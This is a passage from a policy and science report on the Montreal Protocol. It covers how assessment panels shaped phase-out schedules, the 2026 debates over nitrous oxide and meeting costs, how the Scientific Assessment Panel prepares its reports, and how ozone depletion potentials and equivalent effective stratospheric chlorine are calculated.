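| Carbon tetrachloride | 2000 | 1997 | 1996 |
| Halons | 2000 | 1997 | 1994 |
| Methyl chloroform | 2005 | 1996 | 1996 |
| HCFCs | 2040, not binding | 2030 | 2030 |

The chairs had warned that moving the CFC phase-out from 2000 to 1997 could cost several billion dollars, mainly because owners would have to scrap or convert refrigeration equipment early, and that an even earlier date would cost disproportionately more. The parties nevertheless set the phase-out for 1996.

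The halon date is more surprising, since the halon committee had not explicitly considered stopping production before 1997. But it had estimated how much halon was already in fire-extinguishing systems, and thought this stock might maintain systems using halon 1301 for up to 45 years after production ended. The parties therefore had some reason to believe they could stop production early. Counted from 1994, the 45 years end in 2039, just inside the range the fire suppression committee gave in July 2026. The two estimates agree partly by luck, because developing countries could go on producing halons for years after 1994.

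The parties also added methyl bromide to the treaty, even though the relative importance of its natural and human sources was uncertain, according to the synthesis. They did not adopt the strictest option, which would have halved the developing countries' ten-year delay. The chairs had judged this feasible if those countries received enough money and technical help.

### Bringing forward the HCFC phase-out in 2007

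In 2006, developing countries had until 2040 to phase out HCFCs. That year the parties asked TEAP for a report on further measures against ozone depletion, with a focus on these gases. Delegates considered the report in 2007, together with proposals for a faster schedule. The full 2006 assessments were also due for publication in early 2007. In September 2007 the parties moved the developing countries' deadline to 2030, with an allowance until 2040 for servicing existing equipment, averaging 2.5 per cent of the baseline a year.

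The parties could change the controls on HCFCs by adjustment, since HCFCs were already on the treaty's list. HCFCs are also greenhouse gases, and many governments wanted the climate benefit as well as the ozone benefit.

### Nitrous oxide

In its 2010 assessment, SAP reported that human emissions of nitrous oxide, weighted by their effect on ozone, exceeded those of any substance that the Protocol controlled. As of 2026, the parties have set no limit on the gas.

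In July 2026 Lesotho withdrew a proposal that asked only for information from SAP and TEAP, explaining that the African Group needed to discuss it further. Delegates argued about it anyway, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 16 July 2026* (2026) described the debate as heated.

Bahrain, supported by six other countries, argued that governments already had enough to do under the Kigali Amendment, that many developing economies depended on agriculture, and that other conventions were better suited to dealing with nitrous oxide. Switzerland replied that nitrous oxide also had industrial uses, which the Protocol might cover. Switzerland, the European Union, Britain and South Africa welcomed further discussion.

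The agricultural objection is serious because much human-caused nitrous oxide comes from soil microbes acting on nitrogen fertiliser. The Protocol's method of counting production and trade would not capture these emissions, though it could work for some industrial sources.

Russia's objection was much weaker. Its delegate said that nitrous oxide had no connection with atmospheric ozone, which contradicts SAP's findings. On this subject, Russia evidently did not feel the constraint that Parson attributes to authoritative assessments.

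The parties have already asked SAP about nitrous oxide. Their 2023 decision lists it among the substances that might be of concern for the ozone layer, so the report due in December 2026 should cover it. TEAP's eleven topics do not mention it, so governments have requested information on the harm but not on how farmers or factories could reduce emissions. Lesotho's proposal would have added most on reducing emissions.

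### How much the timing shows

Article 6 requires the parties to review the controls after the panels report, so decisions would tend to follow assessments even if delegates ignored their contents. The dates from 1989 to 1992 are therefore not enough to show that the panels had a great deal of influence, although twice in a row the parties tightened the treaty within about a year of the panels' reports.

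The panels probably had little influence on the CFC phase-out date agreed in London, because the European Community and President Bush had endorsed it months before the reports were ready. The addition of methyl chloroform to the treaty's list at London is better evidence of the panels' influence, since those earlier commitments concerned CFCs. The 1989 synthesis reported that this solvent, though it destroyed relatively little ozone per kilogram, was used so heavily that it was contributing about as much to current ozone loss as CFC-12, and that substitutes existed for each of its three main uses.

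Industry was already cutting its use of CFCs before Copenhagen, which complicates the case for the panels' influence there. By late 1991, world CFC consumption was 40 per cent below its 1986 level, and the panel chairs expected developed countries to reach a 50 per cent cut in 1992, three years before the London schedule required it. Governments may have been writing into law a change that firms had largely begun. But those firms knew that the London controls were coming, and the 1989 panels had helped make the case for those controls. The panels could therefore have influenced the Copenhagen decision partly through the cuts that firms had already made.

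The parties had also suggested 1997 before the panels answered, which makes it harder to credit the panels with the idea of an earlier phase-out. The panels could, however, give the parties confidence that it would work. The final dates for methyl chloroform and HCFCs match the chairs' options exactly, so delegates may well have used the synthesis as a working document. Other pressures must have helped set the dates for CFCs and halons, which differ from the chairs' options.

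The case of nitrous oxide shows that a finding of harm is not enough for controls. For CFCs and methyl chloroform, the parties also had a panel's advice that most users could switch. A TEAP report on nitrous oxide would not necessarily lead to controls, however. Governments that do not want to regulate a gas have little reason to ask how it could be done.

### Saving money on the cycle

In 2026 the parties considered slowing the process, mainly to save money. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026) reported that the trust fund for the treaty's operations held $4.7 million in cash at the end of 2025. It projected a balance of $3.4 million to $3.9 million at the end of 2026, depending on how much of their contributions the parties paid. Without changes, the Secretariat expected the balance to fall below the required reserve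 by 2031.

One option was to move the working group online and lengthen the yearly Meeting of the Parties, which would save roughly $1 million a year. Another was to hold the Meeting of the Parties every two years, with the working group meeting in the years between. That would save $1.5 million to $1.73 million a year, and the panels could write progress reports every four years instead of annually. The full assessments would stay on their four-year cycle.

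The two-year plan would have slowed the parties' response to new findings. A proposal that missed the 2029 meeting would have had to wait until 2031, unless the parties called an extraordinary meeting. If the panels issued their progress report in 2028, a discovery made soon afterwards might not appear in a regular report until the 2030 assessment, although the panels would still have a duty to raise anything urgent.

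Reducing the panels' work would also save relatively little money. Between 2022 and 2025, travel by developing-country experts to panel meetings made up only 4 to 6 per cent of the trust fund's yearly costs.

Australia supported meeting every two years, arguing that one year was often too short to see the results of a decision. India, backed by fourteen other countries, feared a backlog of urgent decisions and thought online meetings would make it harder for developing countries to take part. Several delegates blamed the funding shortage on parties that had not paid their contributions.

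The savings that the Ozone Secretariat announced after the November 2026 meeting were much smaller. The parties agreed to shorten the 2027 working group meeting, use translation software for meeting documents, and hold some technical meetings in person less often. They also decided to have the methyl bromide committee report less often. Only four months earlier, the committee had told delegates that atmospheric methyl bromide was no longer falling, because growers and shippers were still using it for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment.

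## How the Scientific Assessment Panel writes its report

The parties choose the topics that SAP must cover, but they have never adopted terms of reference for the panel. Its scientists follow customary procedures, which they can change between assessments without a decision by the parties. The co-chairs, currently four, provide continuity and assemble a new team for each report.

The co-chairs of the 2022 assessment were David Fahey of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), Paul Newman of NASA, John Pyle of the University of Cambridge and Bonfils Safari of the University of Rwanda. NOAA's *Authors, Contributors, and Reviewers* (2022) lists five more scientists who joined them on a steering committee. The co-chairs planned the chapters and chose authors with the committee's advice. NOAA counts more than 200 scientists and support staff from 32 countries in the whole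 team.

### From the first outline to the Geneva meeting

In autumn 2020 the organisers circulated a discussion paper so that other atmospheric scientists could comment on the plan. They then appointed lead authors and review editors for each chapter. Lead authors run the chapter and share the writing with co-authors, and contributors supply smaller pieces. Review editors help make sure the authors deal with reviewers' comments, but do not write the chapter themselves.

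The 2022 report went through three drafts. The timeline in NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* shows one outside review, of the first draft. For the 2026 report, the organisers planned a second outside review and also had the steering committee read both drafts, according to NOAA.

| Step | 2022 assessment | 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Steering committee first meets lead authors | February 2021 | April 2025 |
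| Outside review of first drafts | October 2021 | September–October 2025 |
| Second drafts due | January 2022 | January 2026 |
| Outside review of second drafts | – | April 2026 |
| Journals must have accepted all cited papers | 31 May 2022 | 1 June 2026 |
| Review meeting in Geneva | 25–29 July 2022 | 20–24 July 2026 |
| Full report due | December 2022 | 31 December 2026 |

The deadline for cited papers keeps out results that no journal has reviewed. A finding that misses it by a few weeks may not appear in a full assessment for another four years, although SAP can mention it in a yearly update. The Hunga Tonga volcano erupted under the Pacific in January 2022 and threw an extraordinary amount of water vapour into the stratosphere. By the deadline, SAP had less than five months of published research on the eruption to draw on.

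At the Geneva meeting, the co-chairs, steering committee, lead authors, review editors and invited reviewers spend a week on the chapter conclusions and the summary. They also agree on the highlights and key messages, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Governments do not approve the text, but they go line by line through the main summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate assessment body.

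Governments have some involvement in the assessment, but no delegation can hold up a sentence because it dislikes the policy implications. Fahey works for an American agency, as Newman did in 2022, and NOAA, NASA and the European Commission all support the assessment. Two Secretariat staff members attended the 2022 meeting.

### Three products for different readers

The summary is the part most delegates are likely to read. WMO published the 56-page *Executive Summary. Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) in October 2022, and the 509-page full report followed in December. So when the parties met in Montreal on 31 October, they had the scientists' conclusions but not the finished chapters supporting them.

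The chapters are for specialists and for officials who want to check a particular result. *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer*, which the panel updates with each assessment, is for teachers, journalists and the public. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Maryland, led the small team that wrote the 2022 edition and is the lead author of the next one, which NOAA expects in early 2027.

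### The 2022 recovery dates

*Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion: 2022* projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 in the rest of the world. It used 1980 as the benchmark because that was before the ozone hole appeared.

These dates hold only if current policies remain in place, as WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* points out. The forecasters also assumed how much of the controlled chemicals would still leak from factories and old equipment, and used a middle-of-the-road scenario for greenhouse gases.

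That choice matters because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone. Climate change also speeds up the circulation that carries ozone from the tropics towards the poles. In much of the world, ozone can therefore return to its 1980 level while the stratosphere still holds more chlorine and bromine than in 1980. Antarctic ozone recovers later because chlorine is so destructive in the very cold spring air there. The date of its recovery depends mostly on how quickly equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine, a combined measure of chlorine and bromine, declines.

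The chapter on polar ozone gives a range of 2049 to 2077 for the Antarctic and 2029 to 2051 for the Arctic. The ranges come from the spread among climate models running the same scenario. They do not allow for governments abandoning the treaty or for factories emitting more than the scenario assumes, so the true uncertainty is wider.

Much of this does not reach the public. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Says Ozone Layer Slowly Healing, Hole to Mend by 2066* reported that the hole would mend "in about 43 years", which sounds far more exact than a 28-year range.

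Newman said that the signs of recovery were stronger than they had been four years earlier. Chlorine had fallen by 11.5 per cent from its peak and bromine by 14.5 per cent. The Antarctic ozone hole had been slowly becoming smaller and shallower since 2000, according to MyJoyOnline's *Ozone layer recovery on track to prevent a 0.5C increase*, although weather caused most of the variation in its size between 2019 and 2021.

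### What has changed since 2022

WMO's 2025 update reported that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere had fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole. *MOP 37 Highlights* (Sollberger, Chasek and colleagues, 2025) summarises the preview of the 2026 assessment that SAP gave delegates in November 2025. Chlorine and bromine from the long-lived controlled gases were still declining in the lower atmosphere. In 2024, HFC emissions had a larger warming effect than emissions of all ozone-depleting substances combined.

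The preview also reported rising production of ozone-depleting substances as *feedstock*, the raw material for making other chemicals. The Protocol exempts this use. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exemption was based on an assumption that only 0.5 per cent of the material would escape, and concludes that the emissions are delaying recovery.

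Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reported that feedstock emissions and space debris could together delay recovery by up to a decade, pushing full recovery towards the 2070s. A ten-year delay would move the Antarctic date to 2076, still just inside the range from the 2022 models. The delay would still matter, because the models could be wrong in either direction, while extra emissions can only make recovery later, and governments could act to limit them.

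The size of a single year's ozone hole is much weaker evidence about recovery. The 2025 hole was small and short-lived, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. The hole averaged 25 million square kilometres between 7 September and 13 October. Newman estimated that it could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting substances had stayed at their 2000 peak. NOAA and NASA scientists still expected the ozone layer to recover later this century.

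WMO has published the 55-page executive summary of the 2026 assessment. The full report will again cover ozone-depleting substances, HFCs and the links between ozone and climate. It will also cover stratospheric aerosol injection, which had its first full chapter in the 2022 assessment.

### How aerosol injection entered the assessment

Stratospheric aerosol injection is a proposal to cool the planet by releasing tiny reflective particles, or gases that form them, into the stratosphere. At their 2019 meeting in Rome, the parties asked SAP to assess research on such methods and their possible effect on ozone. The panel gave the subject its own chapter, with Jim Haywood and Simone Tilmes as lead authors.

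Nobody had tried this on a large scale, so the panel relied on models and on evidence from volcanoes. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, for example, put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and ozone levels fell afterwards. Sulphate particles provide surfaces on which chlorine changes from harmless forms into ones that attack ozone. They also absorb heat, which alters the winds that carry ozone around the world.

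The report found that injection could deepen the Antarctic ozone hole and delay its recovery. The danger is greatest in the next few decades, while the stratosphere still holds a lot of chlorine. Elsewhere the result depends on the season and how much material is injected, and some models showed ozone increasing over northern mid-latitudes in winter. The report also stressed how much was still unknown.

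The parties responded by asking for more scientific information about aerosol injection. They discussed the subject in 2023 while negotiating two decisions, according to *Updates from 35th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (MOP35)* (2023) by SilverLining, an American non-profit that supports research in this area. SilverLining noted that it was still a small part of the delegates' work and that delegates from developing countries had little capacity for it. The parties put aerosol injection on SAP's list of topics for 2026. By November 2025 SAP had better estimates of the effect on ozone, and EEAP was studying the consequences for ecosystems on land and at sea.

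So far the parties have placed no controls on injection, and sulphur dioxide is not on the Protocol's lists. The second full assessment will come seven years after their first request. That pace is reasonable while injection is still mostly studied in computer models, but it would be slow if a country or company began spraying.

### The pull towards agreement

*Discerning Experts* (2019), by Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes, Dale Jamieson and four colleagues, examines how experts reached their conclusions in assessments of acid rain, ozone depletion and the West Antarctic ice sheet. It reports that scientists often feel a need to speak with one voice, which the book calls "univocality". Many scientists worry that officials will mistake open disagreement for ignorance and use it as an excuse to do nothing. Watson had much the same worry about the rival ozone reports of the early 1980s.

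A group seeking agreement may report only what all its members accept. Suppose most authors expect an ozone loss of 2 to 5 per cent, while a few think it could reach 20 per cent. They can all sign a statement that losses of 2 to 5 per cent are plausible, and the report may omit the higher figure, which a cautious government would particularly want to know.

Ozone assessments have missed a severe outcome before. The models used for forecasts in the early 1980s left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles, and those reactions later proved essential to the Antarctic ozone hole. Few scientists were pressing to include them at the time, and chemists had little reliable data on them, so the omission was probably due more to ignorance than to a wish to agree.

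SAP's chapters leave room for disagreement because their authors can report a range or describe conflicting evidence. In 2018, for example, William Ball and colleagues published evidence that ozone in the lower stratosphere was still declining over most of the world, a trend that models did not generally reproduce. The 2022 report could discuss this mismatch without resolving it. The pressure to agree is likely to be stronger in Geneva, where the scientists have to settle on a few key messages for people who will not read the chapters. The parties' rules give an author who still disagrees no right to add a minority view.

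A fairly small group also fills many of the senior positions. At least six of the nine members of the 2022 steering committee have a role in the 2026 assessment. Fahey and Safari are still co-chairs, and Lucy Carpenter and Kenneth Jucks, also from the committee, have joined them. According to NOAA lists, Newman is a review editor for a chapter that David Plummer, another former committee member, worked on.

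People who work on the report often also produce the research it assesses. The paper on feedstock emissions has 14 authors. According to NOAA, at least four of them worked on the 2022 chapter about HFCs, two as review editors. Few laboratories worldwide measure these gases, so this overlap is hard to avoid, and the experience is useful. But the overlap makes outside review more important, because authors who have worked together for years may share the same blind spots.

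Scientists from developing countries are least represented at the final stage. The Ozone Secretariat listed 66 people for the 2026 review meeting, only six of them from developing countries (Article 5 parties). In 2022, the treaty's trust fund paid for two experts from these countries to attend.

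## Ozone depletion potential and equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine

Ozone depletion potential (ODP) rates each gas by its capacity to destroy ozone, and the parties use the ratings to check whether they have kept within their limits. Equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC) combines the chlorine and bromine from all these gases into a single figure, which SAP uses to compare possible controls.

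Donald Wuebbles, an atmospheric scientist at the Livermore laboratory, proposed ODP in the early 1980s. ODP is the ozone loss caused by a gas divided by the loss caused by the same mass of CFC-11. Because it is a ratio, it was less sensitive to model errors than Livermore's forecasts of total ozone loss, which kept changing. A model that exaggerates how fast chlorine destroys ozone exaggerates both losses by roughly the same factor, so the error largely cancels.

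### Rating a single gas

To calculate an ODP with a full atmospheric model, scientists assume steady emissions of a gas and run the model until ozone settles at a new level. They repeat the run with the same mass of CFC-11. The ODP is the ozone loss from the gas divided by the ozone loss from CFC-11.

Burkholder, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2022), in *Summary of Abundances, Lifetimes, ODPs, REs, GWPs, and GTPs*, an annex to SAP's 2022 report, also give a shortcut. They call it semiempirical because it relies partly on measurements. For a gas that contains chlorine or bromine, it amounts to:

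$$\mathrm{ODP}_i=\frac{n_{\mathrm{Cl}}+60\,n_{\mathrm{Br}}}{3}\times\frac{f_i}{f_{\text{CFC-11}}}\times\frac{\tau_i}{\tau_{\text{CFC-11}}}\times\frac{M_{\text{CFC-11}}}{M_i}$$

Here *n* is the number of chlorine or bromine atoms in a molecule. The 3 is the number of chlorine atoms in CFC-11, and the 60 is there because a bromine atom destroys about 60 times as much ozone as a chlorine atom. The *fractional release*, *f*, is the share of the gas that has broken down by the time the air reaches a given part of the stratosphere. The gas's average lifetime in the atmosphere is *τ*. Its molecular mass, *M*, matters because a kilogram of a lighter gas contains more molecules.

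HCFC-22 has one chlorine atom, a lifetime of about 12 years and a molecular mass of 86.5. For CFC-11 the lifetime is 52 years and the mass 137.4. Engel, Bönisch and colleagues (2018), in *A refined method for calculating equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine*, put the fractional release at 0.15 for HCFC-22 and 0.47 for CFC-11, in air typical of the lower stratosphere at mid-latitudes. The calculation is then:

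$$\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{0.15}{0.47}\times\frac{12}{52}\times\frac{137.4}{86.5}\approx 0.039$$

The treaty's ODP for HCFC-22, 0.055, is about 40 per cent higher. An older estimate of the compound's fractional release, 0.13, would give an ODP of 0.034. *ODP values used in the Montreal Protocol* (2016), a factsheet that compares the treaty's values with those of five assessments, lists the same figure for SAP's 2014 assessment. The table shows some of the factsheet's values.

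| Gas | Treaty | 1998 | 2006 | 2010 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 1.1 | 1.20 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.034 |
| HCFC-141b | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.102 |
| Methyl bromide | 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.66 | – |
| Halon 1301 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 15.9 | 15.2 |

Compared with the 2014 figures, the treaty's values overstate the harm from a kilogram of carbon tetrachloride by about half and understate the harm from halon 1301 by about a third.

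### Trading one gas against another

Under Article 3 of the Protocol, a government multiplies the tonnes of each gas by its treaty ODP and adds up the results for each group of chemicals. The total, in *ODP tonnes*, must stay within the limit for that group. A country can therefore use more of one HCFC if it uses less of another, but it cannot offset excess halon by cutting CFCs, which are in a different group.

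Suppose a country's baseline is 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, used in air conditioners, and 500 tonnes of HCFC-141b, used to make foam. At the treaty's values, each contributes 55 ODP tonnes, for a total of 110. The country then has to cut its total by 35 per cent, as Article 5 parties had to do by 2020, which leaves it 71.5 ODP tonnes. It could meet the limit in any of these ways:

| Choice | HCFC-22 | HCFC-141b | Total at treaty values | Total at 2014 scientific values |
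|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut both gases equally | 650 t | 325 t | 71.5 | 55 |
| Give up HCFC-141b | 1,300 t | 0 | 71.5 | 44 |
| Give up HCFC-22 | 0 | 650 t | 71.5 | 66 |

This flexibility lets each country start where cuts are cheapest. A country whose foam makers can switch easily might give up HCFC-141b and let its air-conditioning industry grow for a few years. But the treaty counts a tonne of HCFC-141b as equal to only two tonnes of HCFC-22, while the 2014 values make it equal to three. A country that keeps HCFC-141b can therefore comply while doing 50 per cent more damage to the ozone layer than one that uses the same allowance for HCFC-22.

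For some rarer HCFCs, the treaty lists a range instead of a single ODP, because a name such as HCFC-271 covers several molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. Annex C of the Protocol, quoted in US regulations that CustomsMobile republishes, requires governments to use the highest value in the range. The range for HCFC-271 is 0.001 to 0.03, so each tonne counts as 0.03 ODP tonnes. This probably overstates the harm, but it prevents disputes over which value to report.

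### Why the treaty's values stay fixed

A footnote to the Protocol's first list of chemicals describes its ODPs as "estimates based on existing knowledge" that will be reviewed periodically. The parties have updated a few values but kept the original ones for most gases. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Class II Ozone-depleting Substances*, a list of HCFCs, has separate columns for ODPs from the Protocol, US regulations and the 2006 assessment.

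One reason to leave the values unchanged is that they also determine each country's baseline. For a country that uses only one gas, a new ODP would not affect compliance, because it would change the baseline and current use by the same proportion. A country that uses a mixture could exceed its limit without changing its consumption. If the parties adopted the 2014 values, the baseline in the example would fall from 110 to 85 ODP tonnes and the limit from 71.5 to 55. The country that had given up HCFC-22 would be using 66 ODP tonnes and would be in breach, even though its foam makers had invested on the basis of the earlier rules.

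Later assessments can also reverse earlier revisions to a gas's ODP. SAP's estimate for methyl bromide was well below the treaty value of 0.6 in 1998 and slightly above it in 2010. If the parties had adopted each new estimate, they would have relaxed the accounting for this gas and then tightened it.

HCFC-141b is a more extreme case. *A new formulation of equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC)* (Newman, Daniel and colleagues, 2007) estimated from aircraft measurements that only 8 per cent of the gas had broken down in mid-latitude air. Engel and colleagues used 34 per cent, partly because measurements are unreliable for a gas whose concentration is rising quickly. With the lower figure, HCFC-141b's ODP would be about a quarter of its 2014 value, and it would destroy less ozone per tonne than HCFC-22.

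Fixed ODP values may lead countries to cut the wrong gas first. For gases in the same group, this problem shrinks as the limits tighten and disappears once the limit reaches zero, when the ODP no longer matters.

### Adding up all the chlorine and bromine

ODP measures the harm from emitting a gas. It does not give the amount of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere in a particular year, which depends on several decades of emissions. Scientists introduced EESC in the 1990s to estimate that amount from measurements of the gases near the ground. In the version that Newman and colleagues use, it is:

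$$\mathrm{EESC}(t)=\sum_{\text{chlorine}} n_i f_i \rho_i(t)+60\sum_{\text{bromine}} n_i f_i \rho_i(t)$$

For each gas, *ρ* is its concentration, in parts per trillion, when the air entered the stratosphere. The other symbols mean the same as in the ODP formula.

In 2000, for example, air near the ground contained about 263 parts per trillion of CFC-11. Each CFC-11 molecule has three chlorine atoms, and its fractional release was 0.47, so it added about 370 parts per trillion to EESC at mid-latitudes. Methyl bromide was at 8.9 parts per trillion, but its one bromine atom counts as 60 chlorine atoms and its fractional release was 0.60, so it added about 320 parts per trillion. Much of the methyl bromide comes from natural sources, which the treaty cannot control.

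The air also takes years to arrive. Most of it enters the stratosphere over the tropics and drifts towards the poles. In the lower stratosphere, it has spent an average of about three years there by the time it reaches mid-latitudes, and about five and a half by the time it reaches polar regions. Scientists call this average the *mean age* of the air. Any sample is a mixture of air that entered at different times, so *ρ* is a weighted average of past concentrations:

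$$\rho_i(t)=\int_0^\infty \rho_{i,\text{entry}}(t-s)\,G(s)\,ds$$

The function *G*(*s*) gives the proportion of the air that entered *s* years earlier. Older assessments simply used the concentration from exactly three years before.

Older air contains more free chlorine because sunlight has had longer to break down the gases. Newman and colleagues estimated that 23 per cent of CFC-12 had broken down in mid-latitude air, compared with 86 per cent in polar air. They calculated that EESC peaked at 1,931 parts per trillion at mid-latitudes in 1996 and at 4,045 over the poles in 2001.

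### Comparing controls by return date

SAP uses EESC to work out how much a proposed control would help. Its scientists start with current concentrations and estimate future emissions from new production and from *banks*, the gas still held in old refrigerators, foams and other equipment. They calculate how quickly the atmosphere removes each gas, convert the results to EESC, and find the year EESC falls to its 1980 level. Then they change one assumption and see how much that year changes.

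The table's results come from *Scenarios and Information for Policymakers* (Daniel, Reimann and colleagues), the policy comparison chapter of SAP's 2022 report. Wuebbles was one of its review editors.

| Change to the baseline scenario | Mid-latitude return | Polar return |
|---|---|---|
| End all emissions of controlled ozone-depleting substances | 16 years earlier | 19 years earlier |
| End emissions from CFC banks | About 5 years earlier | – |
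| End emissions from feedstock | About 4 years earlier | About 5 years earlier |
| End methyl bromide emissions from quarantine and pre-shipment treatment | About 2 years earlier | About 2 years earlier |
| Add a million tonnes of CFC-11 to the bank | Almost 4 years later | – |

Most of the 16 years in the first row come from gas in existing banks, so recovering and destroying that gas would achieve much more than halting the little production that the treaty still limits. The chapter gives no estimate of how much of the banked gas is recoverable.

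Return dates are useful for ranking options like these, but they make small differences look large. EESC will be falling slowly in the middle of the century, so a slight change in its level can move the date by years. Daniel and colleagues warn that natural variability would make even a change of a few years undetectable in atmospheric measurements, and that the effects of several changes cannot simply be added together.

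The baseline date is also uncertain. Between the 2018 and 2022 assessments, it moved four years later at mid-latitudes and seven years later over the poles, mainly because SAP raised its estimates of the CFC banks. These shifts are as large as the benefit of most of the options in the table.

The same method can quantify the effect of treaty violations. Unexpected emissions of CFC-11, probably from illegal production in eastern Asia, totalled between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes from 2012 to 2019. Daniel and colleagues calculated that these emissions delayed the mid-latitude return by about a year. The delay would be longer if much of the illegal CFC-11 is still inside insulating foam.

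### Why the return dates moved

In its 2006 assessment, the SAP expected EESC at mid-latitudes to return to its 1980 level in 2049. In 2007, Newman and colleagues put the date at 2041, using nearly the same emissions forecast. Almost all of the difference came from their release fractions, which they based on aircraft measurements. The SAP's release fractions came mostly from a computer model. For polar air, Newman and colleagues expected a return in 2067, two years later than the SAP did.

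In sensitivity tests, raising the bromine factor from 60 to 80 delayed the mid-latitude return by little more than a year, while adding one year to the mean age of the air delayed it by about ten. The uncertainty ranges were correspondingly wide: 2028 to 2049 at mid-latitudes and 2056 to 2078 over the Antarctic.

Engel and colleagues found that the chlorine released from CFCs has, on average, been in the stratosphere longer than the air around it. Newman and colleagues had assumed in these calculations that the two were the same age. The longer a CFC molecule has been in the stratosphere, the more likely it is to have broken up. In air with a mean age of three years, the intact CFC-11 has been in the stratosphere for an average of about 1.5 years, and the chlorine released from CFC-11 for about 4.7 years.

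The free chlorine in the stratosphere in 1980 therefore came from gas that had left the ground earlier than scientists had assumed. CFC concentrations were rising fast in the 1970s, so air that left earlier contained less CFC. Engel and colleagues lowered their estimate of mid-latitude EESC in 1980 from 1,154 to 1,065 parts per trillion. This means EESC has further to fall to reach its 1980 level, and the longer travel time also slows its decline. Together these effects moved the estimated return date from 2049 to 2060. The polar date moved by only about two years, because nearly all the gas in polar air has already broken down.

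The new method matched a detailed simulation of stratospheric chemistry much better than the old one did, though a comparison with measured chlorine would be a more direct test. SAP adopted the method for its main projections in 2022.

Lickley, Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *The return to 1980 stratospheric halogen levels*, went back over the five assessments from 2006 to 2022. The published mid-latitude date had moved from 2049 to 2066, a delay of 17 years in 16 years of assessments. When they applied Engel's method to all five, the delay was 12.6 years. They attributed it mainly to these causes:

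- About 4 years came from new methods of estimating banks.
- About 3.5 years came from revised atmospheric lifetimes. SAP raised its estimate for CFC-11 from 45 to 52 years, for example.
- About 3 years came from carbon tetrachloride. The 2006 assessment assumed that emissions would stop by 2015, but they did not.
- About 1 year came from revised figures for past concentrations.

Bank estimates rose partly because SAP changed how it calculated them. In its assessments from 2006 to 2018, SAP relied on TEAP's inventories of equipment and the gas inside it. For the 2022 assessment, it used a statistical method that combined reported production with measured concentrations and allowed for the possibility that companies had produced more than governments reported.

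Delegates could not have seen most of this delay at the time, because the first four assessments all gave dates between 2046 and 2050. Under a single method, each successive date would have been two to four years later than the last. Changes in the formula happened to offset less favourable findings about the gases. A government that wants to know whether the treaty is on course should therefore ask SAP to recalculate its old projections with the new method, as Lickley and colleagues did.

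### Short-lived gases

Both formulas work best for gases that last long enough to spread evenly through the atmosphere, so that a kilogram leaked in Norway has the same effect as one leaked in Thailand. Burkholder and colleagues caution that the ODP of a gas with a lifetime of less than about six months depends on when and where it escapes. If strong storms near the source lift the air quickly, more of the gas reaches the stratosphere before it breaks down.

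The most important example is dichloromethane, an industrial solvent that the treaty does not control. Daniel and colleagues estimated that continued emissions at the current rate would reduce ozone by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 Dobson units between 2020 and 2070. Ending all emissions of the controlled substances would raise ozone by about 2 Dobson units over the same period. The controlled substances therefore no longer account for nearly all of the ozone loss that governments could still prevent, although the upper estimate for dichloromethane is uncertain.

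Standard EESC calculations leave these gases out. Newman and colleagues noted that including them would add 280 to 580 parts per trillion throughout the stratosphere, mostly from natural and industrial bromine compounds.

### Nitrous oxide and a changing climate

The shortcut formula counts only chlorine and bromine, so it would give nitrous oxide an ODP of zero. In 2009 A. R. Ravishankara, John Daniel and Robert Portmann instead calculated a value of 0.017 with an atmospheric model. That is lower than the treaty's value for HCFC-22, but human activity releases roughly ten million tonnes of nitrous oxide a year. Multiplying that mass by the ODP gives about 170,000 ODP tonnes a year, which is why SAP ranked nitrous oxide emissions above those of any controlled substance.

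Nitrous oxide's ODP of 0.017 is less stable than the ODP of a CFC. Nitrogen oxides from the gas destroy ozone, but they also convert some active chlorine into a form that does not. As chlorine declines, this protective effect weakens and each kilogram of nitrous oxide destroys more ozone. Engel and colleagues gave this dependence on chlorine as their reason for leaving nitrous oxide out of EESC.

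EESC calculations normally assume that air will keep moving through the stratosphere at the same speed, but most climate models predict that climate change will speed it up, which would make the air younger. Since a one-year change in mean age moves the return date by about a decade, Newman and colleagues thought the mid-latitude return could come significantly sooner. The relative harm from bromine may also change, and *Reformulating the bromine alpha factor and equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC)* (Klobas, Weisenstein and colleagues, 2020) examines how it could do so in future climates.

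Greenhouse gases also affect ozone recovery, so even a perfect forecast of EESC would not be enough to predict it. The 2022 assessment projects that mid-latitude EESC will return to its 1980 level about 26 years after ozone outside the polar regions does. Engel and colleagues describe EESC as a measure of one influence on the ozone layer, the amount of chlorine and bromine, with everything else held constant.

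### Integrated ozone depletion

If a factory accidentally released a large amount of a short-lived chlorine compound this year, the chlorine would destroy ozone but would leave the stratosphere decades before 2066, so the return date would not change.

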